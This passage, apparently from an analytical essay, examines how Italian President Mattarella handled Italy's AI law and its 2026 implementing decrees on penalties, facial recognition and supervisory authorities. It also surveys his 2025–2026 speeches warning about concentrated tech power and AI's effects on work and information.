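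A president who says nothing when signing a law may still have reservations about it. In spring 2025 the government issued a decree-law limiting the automatic transmission of Italian citizenship by descent to two generations. Mattarella signed the decree and, in May, the law converting it, without public criticism. When he received the elected council that represents Italians abroad on 17 June, he acknowledged that the new rules had caused "disorientation" in their communities and said he hoped that debate would lead to careful thought and perhaps some reconsideration.

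Lauro and Tira find this ambiguous. They argue that if he thought the law was defective, he should have used Article 74, and if he didn't think so, it is unclear why he invited Parliament to think again. Their criticism seems a little strict to me, because a president can think a law is constitutional but unwise. But the episode shows that Mattarella may sign a law without comment despite having doubts that he is willing to express a few weeks later.

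Silence also does not rule out private requests for changes, which outsiders can seldom check, though they sometimes leave a visible trace. On 24 April 2026 the government submitted two texts to Mattarella together: a law converting a decree on public security, and a new decree-law correcting it. LaPresse's *Mattarella signs the security decree law into law and issues an amendment* (2026) reported that he promulgated the law and then issued the correction, which took effect the same day. Somebody had clearly decided before he signed that the law needed changing, but the Quirinale did not say who in its note.

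Mattarella had earlier and quieter opportunities to request changes to the AI law, from the authorisation of the bill in 2024 to its sixteen months in Parliament. Newspapers heard about his requests in the summer of 2025 partly because the majority had to rewrite decrees at the last minute. If his staff had asked a minister to drop a clause from the AI bill a year before the final vote, the published documents could look the same.

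## Implementation and Mattarella's remarks on AI, October 2025 to December 2026

The government had until 10 October 2026, twelve months after the AI law took effect, to adopt the legislative decrees Parliament had asked for. It adopted two, which cover the adaptation of Italian law to the AI Act and the unlawful use of AI. Mattarella issued the first on 9 September 2026 and the second on 7 October, three days before the deadline. No decree on training AI appears to have followed by early December.

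### Deadlines and extensions

Parliamentary committees have sixty days to give an opinion on a draft decree about training (Article 16) or unlawful AI (Article 24(4)). If that period ends shortly before the government's deadline or after it, the law extends the deadline by sixty days, to 9 December 2026.

Decrees that adapt Italian law to the AI Act follow another procedure. In July the Conferenza Unificata (2026), in which ministers consult the regions and local authorities, noted that Article 24(1) refers to Article 31 of Law 234/2012, the general statute on how Italy carries out EU law. That article gives the committees forty days and extends the deadline by three months if a draft is late, in this case to 10 January 2027.

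The government needed neither extension for the two decrees. The cabinet approved the drafts on 10 June 2026, and the government sent one to the Senate on 24 June and the other on 3 July. noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026) reported that the cabinet gave both final approval on 4 August, after opinions from the parliamentary committees, the Conferenza Unificata and the Garante.

The president must issue a legislative decree before the delegation expires, although the Gazzetta can publish it later. A 1988 law therefore requires the government to send him the text at least twenty days before the deadline. Mattarella issued the first decree five weeks after the cabinet's final approval and the second nine weeks after it. The summer break, final drafting checks or requests from the Quirinale could explain the wait, but the dates alone do not show which.

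### What the decrees changed

Legislative Decree 160/2026, which took effect on 30 September, sets the sentences that Parliament had left open for the new crimes involving safety measures. According to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026), leaving out required safety or human-oversight measures in a high-risk system carries one to five years in prison if this endangers life or safety, and two to eight if it endangers state security. Unlawfully altering such a system carries two to six years, or three to ten if state security is at risk.

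The decree also lets people who claim damages obtain the system's technical documentation, sue in a court near their home and claim directly against the insurer. Courts will presume that a breach of the rules caused the harm.

Its most disputed provisions now allow the police to use real-time biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, in exceptional cases and with prior authorisation. A judge authorises its use in criminal investigations, but a public prosecutor can authorise it for crime prevention, for up to fifteen days at a time. Some members of the majority wanted a judge to decide in both cases. The AI Act allows authorisation by a "judicial authority", and Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary. The rule therefore probably complies, although prosecutors are less detached from police work than judges.

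The Garante obtained more after objecting in July to biometric scanning of everyone present at a venue. According to noze, the final text allows facial recognition on video surveillance only after a confirmed offence and requires the authorities to delete images after seven days unless an investigation is open.

Legislative Decree 179/2026, in force since 23 October, sets out the powers of AgID, ACN and the other authorities. It also addresses the clearest conflict between the AI law and the AI Act, over the supervision of high-risk systems in policing, border control and the courts. Studio Cataldi reports that the decree reserves these sectors for the Garante.

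The same decree bars employers from leaving a final decision to hire, discipline or dismiss someone entirely to an automated system, though software may still screen applicants. A dismissal decided entirely by such a system is void. The decree also provides 100 million euros, which Zazoom's *Il decreto sull'intelligenza artificiale approda in Gazzetta* (2026) linked to teacher training. By contrast, the AI law itself ruled out almost all new spending.

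### The missing decree and the amended AI Act

Both drafts sent to the Senate relied on Article 24. The letter accompanying the second (Governo italiano, 2026) lists most of that article's paragraphs but does not mention Article 16, which contains the delegation on training. Of the three delegations, this one most directly concerned the work of the companies that build AI. If the government sent Parliament a separate draft on training before 10 October, it may still have until 9 December to adopt it. Otherwise the delegation has lapsed, and Parliament would have to grant a new one.

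Parliament does not seem to have amended the AI law in its first year, but the EU has amended the AI Act. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus", which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Tufarelli and La Porta 2026). It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

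The government adjusted its penalties to the new dates, so that Italy would not punish companies for ignoring duties that did not yet apply. The new crime of failing to adopt safety measures may therefore lead to few cases before December 2027. The delay presumably also extends the Justice Ministry's control over AI in the ordinary courts, which lasts until the AI Act is fully in effect.

### What Mattarella had said before the signature

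Mattarella had spoken about AI before he signed the law. In his New Year's message of December 2023, he said that the technological revolution had to remain human. In Marseille in February 2025, he asked whether the owners of big technology companies would become the feudal lords of the third millennium. He focused more on Europe falling behind in his speech at Coimbra, Portugal, that May, *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica Sergio Mattarella al XVIII Simposio Cotec Europa* (2025). He listed generative AI with quantum computing, biotechnology and other new industries that need investment on a continental scale. He did not mention the Italian bill, which was then before the Chamber of Deputies.

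Mattarella mentioned AI again in January 2026, when he welcomed seminar participants to the presidential palace. He placed it among the "universal challenges" that go beyond relations between two countries (Quirinale, 2026).

### Venice, June 2026

Mattarella set out his views most fully in Venice on 17 June 2026, at a symposium on AI and work. The Cotec foundations of Italy, Spain and Portugal, which promote innovation, hold the event every year. King Felipe VI of Spain, President António José Seguro of Portugal and European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde attended.

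In *Intervento del Presidente della Repubblica, Sergio Mattarella, al XIX Simposio Cotec* (2026), he began by calling AI a fascinating tool that can raise productivity, improve public services and save people time. He said that earlier technologies mostly affected manual and repetitive work, while AI extends to writing, analysis, design and advice, and that some jobs could disappear. He also expected inequality to grow within and between countries, because AI most helps those who already have capital, energy, data and advanced skills.

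He then turned to the people who control the technology, saying that a very few private actors were moving into areas that states and treaty organisations used to run, starting with space. The English version of Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mattarella* quotes him as saying these actors have become so powerful that "they presume to disregard, if not overturn, every rule". He named nobody, but the mention of space suggests Elon Musk, who runs a rocket company and an AI company. Mattarella asked what values guide the computers behind AI and what goals people had programmed them to pursue. He said that everybody in a free society has to answer for what they do.

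Mattarella, a former constitutional judge, cited an Italian jurist who, he said, challenged the absolute power of states eight hundred years ago by writing that everyone is king in his own house. He added that this does not apply in other people's houses or in shared spaces. By that reasoning, technology companies could run their own businesses but not set the terms of public life.

Mattarella did not want to demonise the technology. He cited Pope Leo XIV's recent first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, which describes work as a place of expression and relationships as well as a livelihood. He also wanted many more people to understand how AI works and to help program it. He said that 99 per cent of the world's population used the new technologies only passively. He gave no source for the figure, which is best taken as rhetoric.

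Mattarella mainly called on the European Union to move from stating principles to taking concrete decisions. He said national governments had to stop hesitating and holding back common action.

It is not entirely clear which decisions he had in mind. He said that writing rules was necessary and that it was time to put policies into operation, which could mean enforcing the AI Act or paying for European AI. I think he more likely meant investment, because he had just called for a stronger "ecosystem" for innovation and did not mention postponing the rules. A listener could still have taken his words as a protest against postponement, since the Gazzetta ufficiale dell'Unione europea (2026), the EU's official journal, dates the European Parliament's position on the Digital Omnibus to 16 June, the day before he spoke.

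### Two statements in September

By September, public debate about AI had grown more anxious. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation and accused the company of playing down the danger to humanity. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported him.

On 14 September Mattarella wrote to Leo XIV, who turned 71 that day. He dwelt on war, contempt for rules, injustice and climate change, then wrote that new technologies opened up unusual possibilities but risked endangering "the centrality of the human being" and widening social and economic gaps.

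Sky TG24's *AI, Mattarella* (2026) presented the letter as part of the debate that Amodei had stirred up. That reads a lot into one sentence of a birthday greeting. The passages the article quoted do not mention a slowdown or the survival of humanity, and Mattarella did not ask the Pope or anyone else to do anything. He had also raised the issue of inequality earlier, in Venice.

He was much more direct the next day, when he received a delegation from the World Jurist Association and the World Law Foundation at the Quirinale. He told the lawyers that innovation must stay anchored to human dignity, freedom and fundamental rights. In remarks quoted in il Giornale's *Il monito di Mattarella sull'AI* (2026), he said that governments and international institutions needed to recover their "lost authority" over private actors of immense financial and technological power, which he said operated outside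 any rule and without regard to the general interest. He hoped that states would hand the future to younger generations and not to machines that could take it from them.

He also told the delegation that political decisions of the moment cannot override inviolable rights. He was therefore asking states to take back power from companies and reminding them that their own power is also limited.

The Gazzetta published the first AI decree the same day. Mattarella had issued it less than a week earlier, but he did not mention it in the quoted remarks.

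His statements appear to have drawn little open criticism, and no technology company seems to have replied publicly. Zazoom's *Mattarella* (2026) links to a headline of 15 September that paired his warning with Meloni's call for global rules. The president and the prime minister seemed to hold similar views, at least on the need for international regulation.

Still, his wording is open to fair objection. Large technology companies in Europe are subject to the AI Act, data protection law and competition law, and European regulators have fined several of them heavily. Some of the industry's leaders had also just backed a slowdown, which is hard to reconcile with a picture of companies that reject all restraint. Mattarella's claim is easier to defend if he means that states find it difficult to make very rich companies obey, or that no authority has the power to set rules for AI worldwide.

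### Florence and the Lateran University

In October Mattarella raised the misuse of AI, first at the Quirinale, at a ceremony for the Stelle al Merito del Lavoro, a state honour for employees, and again in Florence on 26 October, when he opened a festival of Italy's regions and autonomous provinces. According to AGI's report, carried by Zazoom's *Mattarella* (2026), he warned that AI must not become an instrument of domination in the hands of a few, and that without "appropriate regulation" it could bring "improper and uncontrolled" risks. He added that false news was already manipulating information, and he called for quick action. In the reported remarks, he seems to address public authorities in general and does not ask the regions for any particular measure.

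I doubt that Mattarella meant his Florence warning about what might happen without proper regulation to express dissatisfaction with the AI law or the second AI decree. It could sound that way because the law was a year old and the decree had taken effect three days before the speech. But since Venice he had been describing a concentration of power that no single country could deal with, and he had said there that no country should imagine facing the challenge alone.

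On 26 November he spoke at the opening of the academic year at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. He said AI offered attractive prospects but warned that people might respond to it by letting their own intelligence decline. Governing the new tools, he said, required more ability, preparation and intellectual strength.

### How his concerns compare with the law

Mattarella does not mention Law 132/2025 in the Venice speech or in the passages that the press quoted from his letter to the Pope, his address to the jurists, and his October and November remarks.

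The law could have done little about the companies Mattarella criticises. Article 3(5) rules out obligations beyond those in the AI Act, and the European Commission, not an Italian agency, supervises the makers of general-purpose models. When the government presented its draft decrees in June, it stressed that they did not set up an alternative to the European rules, according to a press release republished by Certifico. Mattarella directed his appeals to the EU and international institutions, which could act on them.

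Studio Cataldi reports that the second decree extends trade secret protection to components used in training algorithms. That could make it harder for outsiders to answer Mattarella's question about the values and goals built into AI systems.

The law comes closer to his concerns in hospitals, courts and public offices, where it reserves decisions for people, and the ban on automated dismissals applies a similar principle to employment. In Venice he had endorsed the Pope's demand that AI should not reduce people to a marginal part of automated processes. But his Lateran speech points to a weakness in these rules, since a doctor who is no longer used to making her own diagnoses may sign whatever the system suggests. The second decree at least adds AI to school and university courses and makes it a compulsory subject in doctors' continuing education.

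The law offers much less protection against false news. A fabricated report that misleads voters without harming a particular person could fall outside the deepfake offence, and the clause on democratic debate carries no penalty. EU rules for online platforms might cover such a report.

The law's promise of a "human-centred dimension" resembles Mattarella's words to the Pope about the centrality of the human being, but the phrase did not come from him. It was in the government's bill when the Senate first passed it in March 2025, and it reached the Gazzetta Ufficiale unchanged. Ministers probably borrowed it from the EU, since the first article of the AI Act already calls for "human-centric" AI.
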